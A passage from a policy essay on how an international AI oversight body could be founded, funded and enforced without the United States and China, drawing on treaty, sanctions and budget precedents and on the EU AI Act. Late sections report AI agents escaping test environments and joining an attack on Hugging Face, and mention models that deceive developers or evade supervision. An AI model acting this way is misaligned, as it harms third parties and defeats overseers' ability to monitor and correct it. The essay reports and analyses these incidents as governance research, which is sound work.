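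Critics object that a small and mostly rich group wrote the rules and then punished countries that had no vote on them. The first list included small islands such as Dominica and Niue but none of the task force's own members. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, to which most of the listed countries belonged, shared some of this unease. In 2002 they agreed to help assess countries for a trial period, on condition that the task force did not start another round of blacklisting.

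The task force later resumed listing under a new procedure that also covers its members, and it has grey-listed Iceland, Türkiye and South Africa. It has never listed the United States, although its assessors found serious gaps in American rules on disclosing who owns companies. New laws may also do little to stop laundering. In *Keynote Address by DAG Hri Kumar Nair, S.C*, Singapore's deputy attorney-general said the task force had achieved much but called for a fresh look at whether it was still relevant (Nair, 2019).

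Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed an AI body on this model. It would need intermediaries that developers depend on as heavily as companies depend on banks, most likely cloud computing companies and chip suppliers. The G7 could make a blacklist damaging because its members were home to the world's main financial centres. The largest cloud companies are American, so a founding group without the United States would have little authority over them.

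### Rewriting the seabed rules

Governments adopted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982 after nine years of negotiation. It created an International Seabed Authority to control mining of the deep ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction and to share the benefits. By November 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect a year later, nearly all from developing countries. The United States, West Germany and Britain had refused to sign it, mainly because of the mining rules, and other industrial states had signed but not ratified it.

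The authority would have begun work without most of the states that had the money and technology to mine the seabed. The UN secretary-general had started informal talks with both sides in 1990, and in July 1994 these produced a separate agreement that changed the disputed rules:

| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Mining companies could have to sell their technology to the authority's own mining enterprise | No compulsory sale |
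| The authority's mining enterprise | Members had to help finance its first mine | No duty to finance it; it must start through joint ventures |
| Output | Limits on production, to protect mines on land | No such limits |
| Voting | Industrial states could lose votes on many questions | Groups of states with shared interests, including major consumers of the minerals, can block council decisions; the largest economy has a right to a seat |
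| Later changes | A review conference could adopt amendments that bound every member | Clause no longer applies |

The negotiators avoided the convention's slow amendment procedure. The new agreement overrides the old text where they conflict, and any state that ratified the convention after July 1994 automatically accepted the agreement too. States that had already ratified the convention could accept the agreement through a simplified procedure, in some cases by not objecting within a year. The General Assembly adopted the agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions.

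Germany joined in 1994, Japan, France and China in 1996, and Russia and Britain in 1997. The convention now has about 170 members. The new terms were probably the main reason the Western states joined, since their objections had focused on the old ones. Developing countries also had less to lose than in 1982, because metal prices had fallen and commercial mining of the deep seabed looked decades away.

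The United States did not join, even though the 1994 agreement gave its government most of what it had asked for. President Clinton's administration signed the agreement and sent it to the Senate with the convention. The foreign relations committee approved them in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate has never voted on them. The negotiators could do little about senators who opposed the treaty for reasons other than the government's. The United States has still not taken up the council seat that the agreement offers it.

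The founders gave up a lot to gain new members. Many developing countries had wanted the authority to spread technology and wealth from rich countries to poor ones, and the new agreement removed the strongest means of doing so. For an AI body, the equivalent might be dropping mandatory testing to win American membership, which would leave the founders with a larger organisation that oversaw less. They would be wise to decide in advance which rules they will not trade away, and to find out whether the American president could get the revised treaty through the Senate.

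### Easy entry and easy exit

The International Renewable Energy Agency grew about as quickly as the ozone treaty did, although it had no penalties and no fund to cover its members' costs. Germany, Denmark and Spain promoted it, partly because they thought existing energy organisations neglected wind and solar power. Seventy-five states signed its statute in Bonn in January 2009. The United States, China, Japan and Britain were not among them. The statute took effect in July 2010, after 25 ratifications, and the agency now has about 170 members.

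Members pay a contribution set by an agreed scale and can use the agency's data, advice and training. They do not have to build any renewable energy. Governments therefore had little reason to stay out once the agency existed. The United States signed the statute five months after the Bonn conference and joined in 2011, and China announced in 2013 that it would join.

Because the agency imposed no duties, it was also easy to leave, and President Trump's withdrawal order of January 2026 covered it. It is still an encouraging precedent for an AI body that compiles evidence or trains officials, which could start without the major developers and reasonably expect some of them to join later. It is much less encouraging for a body that would inspect laboratories.

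### What founders must have to offer

The founders who attracted outsiders had something the outsiders needed, except where membership required almost nothing of members. The ozone treaty's members had the largest markets for electronics, and the G7 had the banks. Even the seabed negotiators could offer secure legal title, which companies wanted before they would invest in a mine.

The countries that signed the Nordic call have less to offer. Their strongest asset would be the EU's market, if the whole EU took part, but it would give them little influence over models that a company uses only at home. A few countries also supply essential equipment for making advanced chips, but using this as pressure would invite retaliation.

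Founders with limited influence could begin with modest duties and strengthen them as membership grows, as happened with the ozone treaty. In 1987 its members agreed only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Within five years they had decided that developed countries would end almost all use by the end of 1995. They could do this quickly because the treaty lets a large majority tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds every member without a new ratification. In practice, the members acted by consensus.

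A similar clause would let an AI body keep up with new models. But it would also allow the duties the United States and China accepted on joining to grow without their consent. Giving each country a veto over decisions on frontier models would prevent this, but either one could then keep the limits as weak as they were when it joined.

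## Paying for a body when the largest contributors are absent

The United States and China are the two largest contributors to most worldwide organisations. A body founded without them has to raise its money elsewhere, and how hard that is depends on how much the body costs and what kind of payments it relies on.

An assessed contribution is a payment that members owe under an agreed scale. A voluntary contribution is one that the donor can usually reserve for a chosen project or stop. Some bodies have considered options in between. According to IPPC (2017), members of the International Plant Protection Convention, a treaty against crop pests, considered voluntary payments in the amounts that the UN's formula would produce. They also considered mandatory dues, but the convention had no clause for these and would have had to be revised. Founders who want mandatory dues should therefore include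 them in the original agreement.

### How the UN scale works

Many organisations adapt the scale that the UN uses for its own regular budget. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) gives the elements for 2025–27, which work roughly like this:

1. Take each country's national income, averaged over three and six years, and convert it to dollars.
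2. Subtract an allowance for foreign debt.
3. Reduce the figure for countries whose income per person is below the world average, by 80% of the shortfall. A country at 40% of the average is 60% below it, so its figure falls by 48%. Richer countries make up the difference.
4. Apply the limits. Nobody pays less than 0.001% or more than 22%, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01%.

The United States pays the maximum of 22%. China's share rose 4.75 percentage points in a single revision, to 20.004%, while Japan's, the third largest, fell to 6.93% (The Japan Times, 2024).

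Without the United States and China, the remaining members account for 58% of the scale. To raise the same budget, each must pay 1/0.58, or about 1.72 times, its normal share, so a state at 6% would pay about 10.3%. If only the United States were missing, each would pay 1.28 times its normal share.

When a funding scale charges powerful states more, their absence costs the remaining members more. The permanent members of the Security Council pay extra for peacekeeping, and according to United Nations figures for 2025, the American share is 26.2% and the Chinese share is 23.8%. Without those two countries, the other members would have to pay twice as much to cover the same budget. If an AI body charged its members by their share of the world's AI compute, the absence of the same two countries would make the others pay more than five times as much.

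A body can adjust the UN scale, as the IAEA does. Its scale of contributions for 2025, *2025 年成员国经常预算会费分摊比额表* (2024), first multiplies the UN shares by a coefficient to account for the difference between IAEA and UN membership. It then charges 32 members more than their basic share to cover inspection costs from which other members are fully or partly shielded.

### What an AI body might cost

Norway's prime minister compared the institution proposed in the Nordic call to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Nuclear inspections are therefore a natural comparison for costs, though probably near the upper end of the range. The International Tropical Timber Organization is at the lower end, and it reports an administrative budget of $6.1 million for 2026.

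| Body or programme | Approximate cost per year | What the money pays for |
|---|---|---|
| International Tropical Timber Organization | $6 million | A small secretariat |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million (nearly $90 million) | Tests of frontier models, and research |
| Test-ban treaty organisation | $130 million | A worldwide network of monitoring stations |
| IAEA nuclear inspections | €160 million (over $180 million) | Checks covering more than 1,300 facilities and other locations |

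On these figures, a secretariat that wrote standards and held meetings might need $5–10 million a year, and a body that also tested models might need about $100 million. Inspecting laboratories and data centres might bring the total to $300 million. These are rough guesses. An AI body would visit far fewer sites than the IAEA does, but it would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

The next table divides a $100 million budget according to the UN scale. The last row uses the 20 countries on the President of Finland's original list of signatories to the Nordic call.

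| Members | Their share of the UN scale | Germany pays | Canada pays | Kenya pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All UN members | 100% | $5.7 million | $2.5 million | $37,000 |
| All except the US and China | 58.0% | $9.8 million | $4.4 million | $64,000 |
| Nordic call countries plus Japan, Britain and France | 32.6% | $17.4 million | $7.8 million | $113,000 |
| Nordic call countries alone | 17.9% | $31.9 million | $14.2 million | $207,000 |

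Germany alone would owe almost a third of the budget of a body founded by the Nordic call countries. Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and the Netherlands would together owe three-quarters. If the founders copied the UN's 22% ceiling on any member's share, Germany would save about $10 million and Canada's bill would rise to $16.3 million.

Governments of this size can afford such sums. Britain already spends nearly $90 million a year on its own institute, about as much as the testing body would cost. Adding Japan, Britain and France would nearly halve everyone else's bill, so recruiting willing middle powers would help the budget more than waiting for a superpower. Germany would owe about $96 million for the $300 million version, which would be harder to defend at home, especially if the countries with most of the AI industry paid nothing.

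### What happened to real budgets

The International Criminal Court has never received dues from the United States, China or Russia. It divides its budget of about €200 million a year among its members using the scale that sets countries' shares of the UN budget, adjusted for its own membership. Its members account for about 47% of the UN scale, so each member's percentage share of the court's budget is roughly 2.1 times its UN share. Japan owes about 15%, Germany 12%, and Britain and France about 8% each. Together with Italy, they owe nearly half the budget.

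The court has had tight budgets because for years its largest contributors pressed for little or no budget growth while its caseload increased. Some members also pay late, and they have regularly ended the year owing the court tens of millions of euros. Brazil was among the largest debtors for a long time. A member loses its vote once it is two years behind. Member states owe these debts, so the absence of the great powers explains only part of the court's financial trouble.

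The World Health Organization (WHO) had a much worse shock because it had built its programmes around American money. Its budget for 2022–23 was $6.12 billion, of which members' dues made up only $957 million, according to Medical Xpress (2022). The American share of those dues was $219 million, or 3.6% of the whole budget, but the United States gave about $1.3 billion in total over those two years, about a fifth of the budget. Most American contributions were voluntary, as Health Policy Watch noted, and no scale of dues requires other members to replace voluntary contributions.

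The United States' withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) took effect in January 2026, with about $260 million in US dues unpaid. WHO had already cut its planned 2026–27 budget from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and decided to reduce its staff by nearly a quarter.

Before the US withdrawal, WHO's members had begun raising dues so that they would cover half of the budget by 2030–31. The plan depended increasingly on China, whose share of the dues was to rise from 15% to 20% under the new UN scale, according to Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*. China questioned whether members needed to raise dues by another 20% and asked for options as low as 5%, Health Policy Watch reported, but members approved the 20% increase in May 2025. China had less power here than Russia had over the Kyoto Protocol because it could not block the increase alone, but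 the US withdrawal had strengthened its bargaining position, as it had Russia's.

China also promised WHO $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year, about a sixth of what the United States had been giving. Growth in China's dues might account for much of that. Founders should not assume that one superpower will replace the other's contributions.

The United States stopped paying its dues to UNESCO in 2011 and left seven years later. It has since rejoined, but is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. UNESCO is better able to cope this time because it has found other donors, and American money makes up only about 8% of its total budget.

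President Trump's withdrawal order of January 2026 covered 66 bodies, 31 in the UN system and 35 outside it. Many of them are small, so withdrawing saves the United States little but can leave a large gap in each body's budget. Congress provided $1.54 billion for dues to international organisations in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues*. About half of that would cover the American share of the UN's regular budget, and the order did not take the United States out of the UN itself. The timber organisation was on the list. Producing countries pay half of its dues and consuming countries pay the other half, so the gap falls first on the other consuming countries.

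Yet the UN's problem may be more serious, because a member that stays but does not pay can do more damage than a state that never joined. The organisation has already hired staff and planned work expecting the money. In February 2026 the United States owed the UN's regular budget about $2.2 billion, including that year's bill, which was nearly three years of dues.

A new AI body without the United States would be poorer from the start, like the court, but it would avoid that danger because it would have no American-funded staff to dismiss. If the United States later joined, the other members could protect themselves by putting its dues into equipment or a reserve rather than permanent posts, at least for the first few years.

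### Money is not the same as reach

Losing a large contributor reduces a body's income. It may also reduce the body's ability to do its task, but several organisations have had one problem without the other.

The test-ban organisation gets money from states that keep its treaty out of force by not ratifying it. All signatories owe dues, including the United States and China, which have not ratified and together owe more than two-fifths of the budget. Their money helps run the monitoring stations, but the organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. The International Criminal Court, by contrast, can open a case about crimes on a member's territory without American, Chinese or Russian money, but must fund the work from a smaller pool of contributors.

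WHO lost some funding and some information about disease when the United States left. It depends on national laboratories for that information, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was one of a handful of centres that analysed flu viruses to help WHO choose the strains for each season's vaccine. Germany or Japan could replace the US dues much more easily than the CDC's knowledge and samples.

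How far money can make up for a country's absence from an AI body depends partly on how that country's developers release their models. Testers with enough chips can examine an open-weight model without the developer's permission. With another $50 million, a body could therefore examine many more of the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish, even if China stayed out. It could also pay for ordinary access to American models on public sale, but the money would not get its testers into OpenAI or Anthropic to examine a model before release. In this respect, money can make up for China's absence better than for the United States', though only once a model is public.

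If the United States joined and paid 22% of the dues but denied the body access to its companies' unreleased models, the body could hire more staff but would learn little more about frontier development. Founders who have to bargain with the United States should therefore ask for access before money.

### One dominant funder

A group without the United States could instead let one rich member pay for most of the work. *Follow the money*, a study of how treaty secretariats are financed, argues that budget negotiations are one way to see how much control governments have over an organisation's staff. A state that pays most of the bill can get its way without a formal veto, because everyone knows the organisation would lose most of its funding if that state stopped paying.

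The United States and Japan never joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched and funds more than any other member. China holds about 31% of the shares and nearly 27% of the votes. Major decisions need 75% of the votes, so China can block them alone.

The evidence is mixed on how China has used this position. In 2023 the bank's head of communications, a Canadian, resigned and accused the Chinese Communist Party of dominating it. Canada suspended its dealings with the bank, which denied the accusation and said an internal review had found no evidence for it. But India, one of China's main rivals, has been the bank's largest borrower. The bank also raises money on international markets, so it has to convince lenders that its projects are sound. An AI oversight body would have no lenders, and few outsiders could tell whether it had treated its main funder's companies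 leniently.

WAICO, the Shanghai AI organisation, may come to depend on China even more, although its founding agreement gives China less formal power. Under Article 9, as Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains, WAICO can raise money in several ways:

- Members pay annual dues based on their contribution class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. WAICO's council can also take their level of development and capacity to pay into account.
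- Governments, international organisations, companies and individuals can contribute if the council approves. Their money must not restrict or distort the organisation's purposes.
- WAICO can earn revenue from cooperative projects.

The postal scale spreads dues much more evenly than the UN scale. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 WAICO members. On the UN scale, China would owe about 77% of their dues and Russia 8%. The postal classes run from one unit to 50, with half a unit for the least developed countries. If China paid 50 units and 37 other members averaged three each, China would owe 31%.

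Flatter dues would make WAICO look less like a Chinese agency, but would limit how much it can raise. If poor members could afford $20,000 per unit, the 161 units in this example would bring in $3.2 million a year, about half the timber organisation's budget. A larger budget would need voluntary contributions, and China is the obvious source.

In theory, other members could outvote China on the budget. The council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of the membership. If all 38 founding members ratified, 18 votes could be enough to pass a budget. That gives China a reason to keep the common budget small and pay for projects it manages itself.

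Although little was known about WAICO's funding in August 2026, Xi Jinping had already promised Chinese training courses for developing countries, new cooperation centres and a weather-warning system that uses AI. Veronika Blablová, in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), describes WAICO as mostly a container for activities that China already carries out with individual countries.

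China's share of the dues will be largest at first, because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China has ratified, and Klerk.ru, a Russian business news site, reports that Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November 2026. If the third member were a small country, China would owe about 90% of the dues on the UN scale of assessments.

A body can also come to depend on its host government, though to a lesser degree. WCL, a coalition of British conservation groups, compared the headquarters arrangements of several environmental treaty bodies and found that one received half its budget from its host government. Australia offered free offices and other support for up to six years to attract the secretariat of a treaty protecting albatrosses. A similar offer from Finland or Canada could help an AI body start quickly, but it would be safer if the money declined on a fixed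 timetable, so that the other members had to take over the funding.

### Company money

AI companies could easily pay for an oversight body. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres called for a $3 billion global AI fund and pointed out that this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. The fund was for skills and computing in poorer countries, for which his July 2025 report had also proposed voluntary funding. Paying for training courses in Kenya or Senegal gives a company little influence over safety rules, but a company that funds the people who judge its own models can threaten to withdraw the money.

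Companies already support some projects run by government testers. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Microsoft have supported the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, with cash or computing. The fund gives grants to outside researchers, so the companies are not directly paying for tests of their own models. Still, a government institute that wanted more such support might hesitate to publish a result that would embarrass a company.

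Free computing power and early access to models raise the same problem. They may be worth more than a cash donation, and a company can withdraw them with less publicity.

Regulators in other fields reduce this pressure by making payment compulsory. Fees from industry provide nearly half the budget of the US Food and Drug Administration. A drug company pays for a review whatever the result, so it cannot use the fee to reward a favourable decision. But the fee law expires every five years, and the agency negotiates with the industry over targets such as review times before Congress renews it. Compulsory fees therefore protect individual decisions from industry pressure better than they protect the rules the agency works under.

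The EU charges the largest online platforms for the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. A company that makes a loss owes nothing, so a similar fee for AI developers would exempt any that are unprofitable. In 2025 an EU court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the European Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act.

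An AI body could avoid both defects by charging developers a share of their revenue and putting the formula in its treaty. If developers earned $50 billion a year in members' markets, a fee of 0.2% would raise $100 million, enough for the testing body described above. Member governments would collect the fee as a condition of selling in their markets, so the body could receive money from American companies even if the United States were not a member.

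However, a few companies would pay most of this fee, and the body would lose a company's contribution if that company left the members' markets. Governments would still need to guarantee testers' salaries from their own dues. If the Nordic call countries shared the cost of a core staff at $30 million a year, Germany would pay about $9.6 million of it.

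## What a body can see and enforce when the overseen are outside

An oversight body that can pay its staff still needs to gather information about developers, judge whether their conduct is acceptable, and act on that judgment. A power that has not joined can obstruct some of this work. It can keep inspectors out of its territory, and its companies can keep selling what members refuse to sell. But it cannot hide everything from outsiders or stop them from drawing conclusions.

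### Detecting nuclear tests from a distance

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) gathers information even about states that never accepted its treaty. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its network will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By the end of 2025 it had certified 293 of the stations. The instruments record shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

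The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, although North Korea has not signed the treaty. The largest took place on 3 September 2017. The CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) records what happened next:

1. Thirty-six seismic stations contributed to the first automatic detection, which put the magnitude at 5.8. Member states received the data immediately and an automatic analysis about an hour later.
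2. Two days later, analysts issued a bulletin that used data from 131 seismic stations. They narrowed the location to 109 square kilometres around North Korea's test site. The final estimate of the magnitude was 6.1.
3. The analysts concluded that the signals matched a man-made explosion. A smaller event eight and a half minutes later was probably the collapse of the underground cavity.
4. The organisation looked for radioactive gas, which would have confirmed that the explosion was nuclear, but found none.

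Distance did not stop NORSAR, a Norwegian research institute, from detecting North Korea's 2017 nuclear test. Its *Summing up the nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* reports that NORSAR's stations recorded the explosion from 7,360 km away, 11 minutes after it happened.

The missing gas mattered little in 2017 because North Korea had announced the test, but such gaps matter more when a government denies having tested. In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly testing a weapon on 22 June 2020. An American official put the magnitude at about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The network had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, but the CTBTO (2026) said it could not determine their cause from this data alone.

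The events were far below the size the network can reliably identify. The CTBTO (2026) had earlier put that limit at about 500 tonnes of TNT, or 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. One analyst told NPR (2026) that the signal was weak, came from a single station and could have been natural. China forcefully denied the accusation.

A site inspection might have settled the matter, but none can take place until the treaty is in force. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed an inspection in Namibia, the organisation's head told Kommersant. Some played officials of the inspected state.

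The organisation can monitor North Korea without its consent, but it needs the consent of the countries that host its stations. Russia hosts 32 of the 337 facilities and still sends their data to Vienna, despite having revoked its ratification. The United States and China also host stations. Only 50 of the 89 host countries have signed formal agreements with the organisation, which leaves much of the network relying on looser cooperation. Such cooperation is mildly encouraging for an AI body, because a state that refuses binding limits may still share information.

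The CTBTO also leaves each member state to decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion. This probably makes it easier for rival powers to keep supplying data, but no one has the authority to settle a dispute. An AI body could likewise publish test results and let governments draw their own conclusions. It could instead declare a model unsafe without the developer's consent, but the developer would know far more about the model and could dispute the finding.

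### The League of Nations and American oil

The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, passed judgment on a state without that state's consent. In October 1935 it decided that Italy had broken the League's Covenant by invading Ethiopia. From 18 November its members banned loans to Italy, imports of Italian goods, and exports of arms and certain other war supplies to Italy. Ristuccia notes in *1935 Sanctions Against Italy* that almost all members complied, yet the sanctions had little or no effect on the war. Italian troops entered the Ethiopian capital in May 1936, and the League decided in July to end the sanctions.

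The League's export ban did not cover oil, coal or steel. TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia* explains that the League left out such goods because Italy could buy them from non-members, notably the United States. The American government prohibited arms sales to both sides but left its companies free to sell oil. They shipped 348,091 barrels of petroleum to Italy between August and December 1934 and 2,508,213, about seven times as much, in the same months of 1935, according to figures in *Italy and Abyssinia* in Hansard, the British parliamentary record.

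In February 1936 the League's experts reported on whether an oil embargo against Italy would work. According to *The Consul at Geneva (Gilbert) to the Secretary of State*, they found that it would be effective if all the participating members stopped selling and the United States limited its exports to their normal pre-1935 level. If the members acted alone, Italy would only find oil more expensive and harder to buy. The United States had supplied a small share of Italy's oil imports before the crisis, 6.6% in 1934, according to a press report in Papers Past's *America and Oil Sanctions*.

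Leakage would have weakened a coal embargo too. Ristuccia estimates that Italy needed 11 million tonnes of coal during the eight months of sanctions. Stocks, domestic mines and deliveries from Germany, which had left the League, would have provided 8.6 million. That would have left Italy 22% short, and Ristuccia concludes that its industry could have coped.

British and French reluctance mattered at least as much as leakage. Both governments wanted Italy's help against Nazi Germany. League members postponed a decision on oil in November and dropped the idea in January. When the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, revived it in March, opponents in the British and French cabinets blocked it. The two governments had also ruled out closing the Suez Canal to Italian ships, although the British Admiralty believed that closing it would be enough to defeat Italy. Leakage gave reluctant ministers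 a respectable argument against an oil embargo, but it does not explain the decision on the canal, which the two governments could have closed without American help.

An embargo might have come too late in any case. Italy had at least 700,000 tonnes of oil in stock, and its forces in Africa used 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes a month. If the army had priority for that oil, it could have fought for almost two years. Ristuccia concludes that only American participation could have made an embargo on crude oil work. But his calculation leaves out refined fuels, and a wider embargo might have needed less American help. Mussolini reportedly told Hitler in 1938 that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week, which is hard to reconcile with the size of Italy's stocks.

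An AI oversight body could fail for two reasons. If its members refused to supply a developer with chips or cloud computing, a non-member might supply them instead. Members that depend on a major power outside the body for defence or trade may also never refuse.

### What outsiders can learn about AI

A large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, but it produces no distinctive signal that a distant station could record. Outsiders have to combine several less direct sources:

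| Subject | What outsiders can do without the developer's help | What they still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Models on public sale | Pay for access and test them | Versions without safeguards, and newer models |
| Open-weight models | Download, test and modify them | How the developer trained them |
| Chips | Estimate totals from sales and customs data | Many smuggled chips, and what each chip is doing |
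| Data centres | Estimate size and power use from satellite images | Whether the computers are training a model or serving customers |

Outside tests are best at finding dangers that depend on what customers can do with a released model. For example, testers can measure how much the model helps with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and how easily users can get around its safeguards. A body that could test only open-weight models would still learn roughly what the leading companies had been selling a few months earlier, but it would know less about what those companies were using internally.

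Researchers disagree about how much anyone can verify. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that inspectors cannot examine a model as they would a nuclear reactor, because the ingredients of AI are spread across the world economy. That is a fair point about software and skilled people, but less so about chips. According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), chip production is concentrated enough for auditors to uncover large hidden projects. They would compare the leading producers' sales records with the computing power that known projects declare, then check satellite images and electricity use.

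A body without the United States would have trouble getting those sales records, because the American government could force Nvidia to hand them over but Canada or Norway could not. Without the records, analysts would have to rely on estimates as uncertain as those of how many chips have been smuggled into China.

Even complete records would not reveal what a developer was doing with its chips. The AI Frontiers article proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies. They would be able to read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, and to question employees. Several important risks would be hard to assess without access of this kind:

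- A developer may lose control of a model before releasing it. In July 2026 more than 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Outsiders could notice because the agents had attacked another company. An agent that deceived its developer without leaving the company's network might leave no trace outside.
- A company may use its models to design their successors with little human involvement. An inspector could check which projects used the most computing power and whether they were meant to make models more capable. In a satellite image, the same data centre would look no different if it were answering customers' questions.
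- An unreleased model may already have dangerous skills that a thief or an employee could misuse.
- A developer may train a model in a way that encourages it to cheat or evade supervision. Outside testers may later find the behaviour, but they will struggle to identify its cause or tell whether the next model has the same fault.

Some governments have examined models before general release, but only because the companies agreed. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute could test it but European authorities could not. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model for cybersecurity work.

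### How a large market reaches foreign companies

League members could not change American law in 1935, but they tried to influence American oil companies. *American Trade with Italy*, in Papers Past, cites a *Daily Mail* report that some members threatened to move their oil orders to countries such as Romania if Standard Oil and others kept supplying Italy. The EU's AI Act uses market access more systematically by also binding foreign companies that sell in the EU.

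Since August 2025 the Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Each developer must keep technical documents for the regulator, publish a summary of its training data and follow EU copyright rules. Developers of the most advanced models have additional duties:

- They must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, when they know they are developing such a model.
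- They must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and AI acting outside human control.
- They must have outside experts test the model, and must monitor it after release.
- They must report serious incidents.

Some of these duties begin before release, so the Commission can learn things that satellites and public tests would miss, but only if the developer intends to sell the model in Europe.

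The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission explains that officials prefer to start with technical discussions. If these fail, the office can demand information or access to the model for its own tests, or order the company to reduce a risk. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide sales, or have it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. EUbusiness reports that models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

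The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. In September a Commission spokesman publicly pointed out that the Commission could recall a model, which Cornelißen (2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*) describes as a new step in response to specific incidents.

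On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU had been affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

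The AI Office still depends heavily on what companies tell it. According to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), an official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of incidents before they became public. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press and lacked an overall view. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Even a legal duty to report therefore cannot ensure that the Office learns of every incident.

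European campaigners and researchers complained in an open letter that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself. The Commission is building secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Its staff is small for the task: the AI Office had 145 employees in July, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more employees.

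The law is also unclear about conduct inside a laboratory. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers think it does not cover models that are still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. If the courts agree, the Act will cover the escapes that outsiders are most likely to hear about anyway, but will do little about a dangerous experiment that stays inside the company.

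On-site inspection is another weak point. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes a power to enter premises and interview people when investigating certain AI systems, which are products built on models. For models, it mentions only information requests and evaluations. In any case, EU officials could hardly search an office in San Francisco without American consent.

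### Withheld products and retaliation

A company that dislikes these rules can keep its products out of Europe. But a company with worldwide sales of $40 billion a year, including $8 billion in the EU, would face a fine of at most $1.2 billion, while leaving the EU would lose it $8 billion in sales every year. Few companies would leave to avoid the fine, and the threat of losing the market should worry them more than the fine.

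Delaying one new model would cost a company much less than leaving Europe. If the model would have brought in a quarter of the company's European sales, a three-month delay would cost $500 million, or less if customers kept paying for older models. The EU therefore has less influence over when a company releases its newest model than over whether the company stays in Europe. A delay would also give Europeans limited protection, since criminals elsewhere could use the model to attack them.

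Members could make withholding more expensive by setting the same conditions in several markets. If Japan, Britain and Canada adopted the EU's testing rules, a company that refused outside tests would lose customers in all of them. But Chatham House, a British think tank, finds that the "Brussels effect", in which other countries adopt EU standards unprompted, has not yet appeared in AI.

The American government may also retaliate on a company's behalf. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Chatham House lists fear of an American backlash among the reasons the EU has shifted from safety to competitiveness. The threat of retaliation can weaken enforcement before anyone imposes a tariff, because a company that expects Washington's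 protection has less reason to cooperate.

The EU has not backed down so far. After fining Google, it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic by letter, but letters carry little risk. A large fine, or an order to withdraw a popular American model, would be a much better test of whether European governments are willing to accept retaliation. The League's members also cooperated on the easier sanctions but hesitated over oil.

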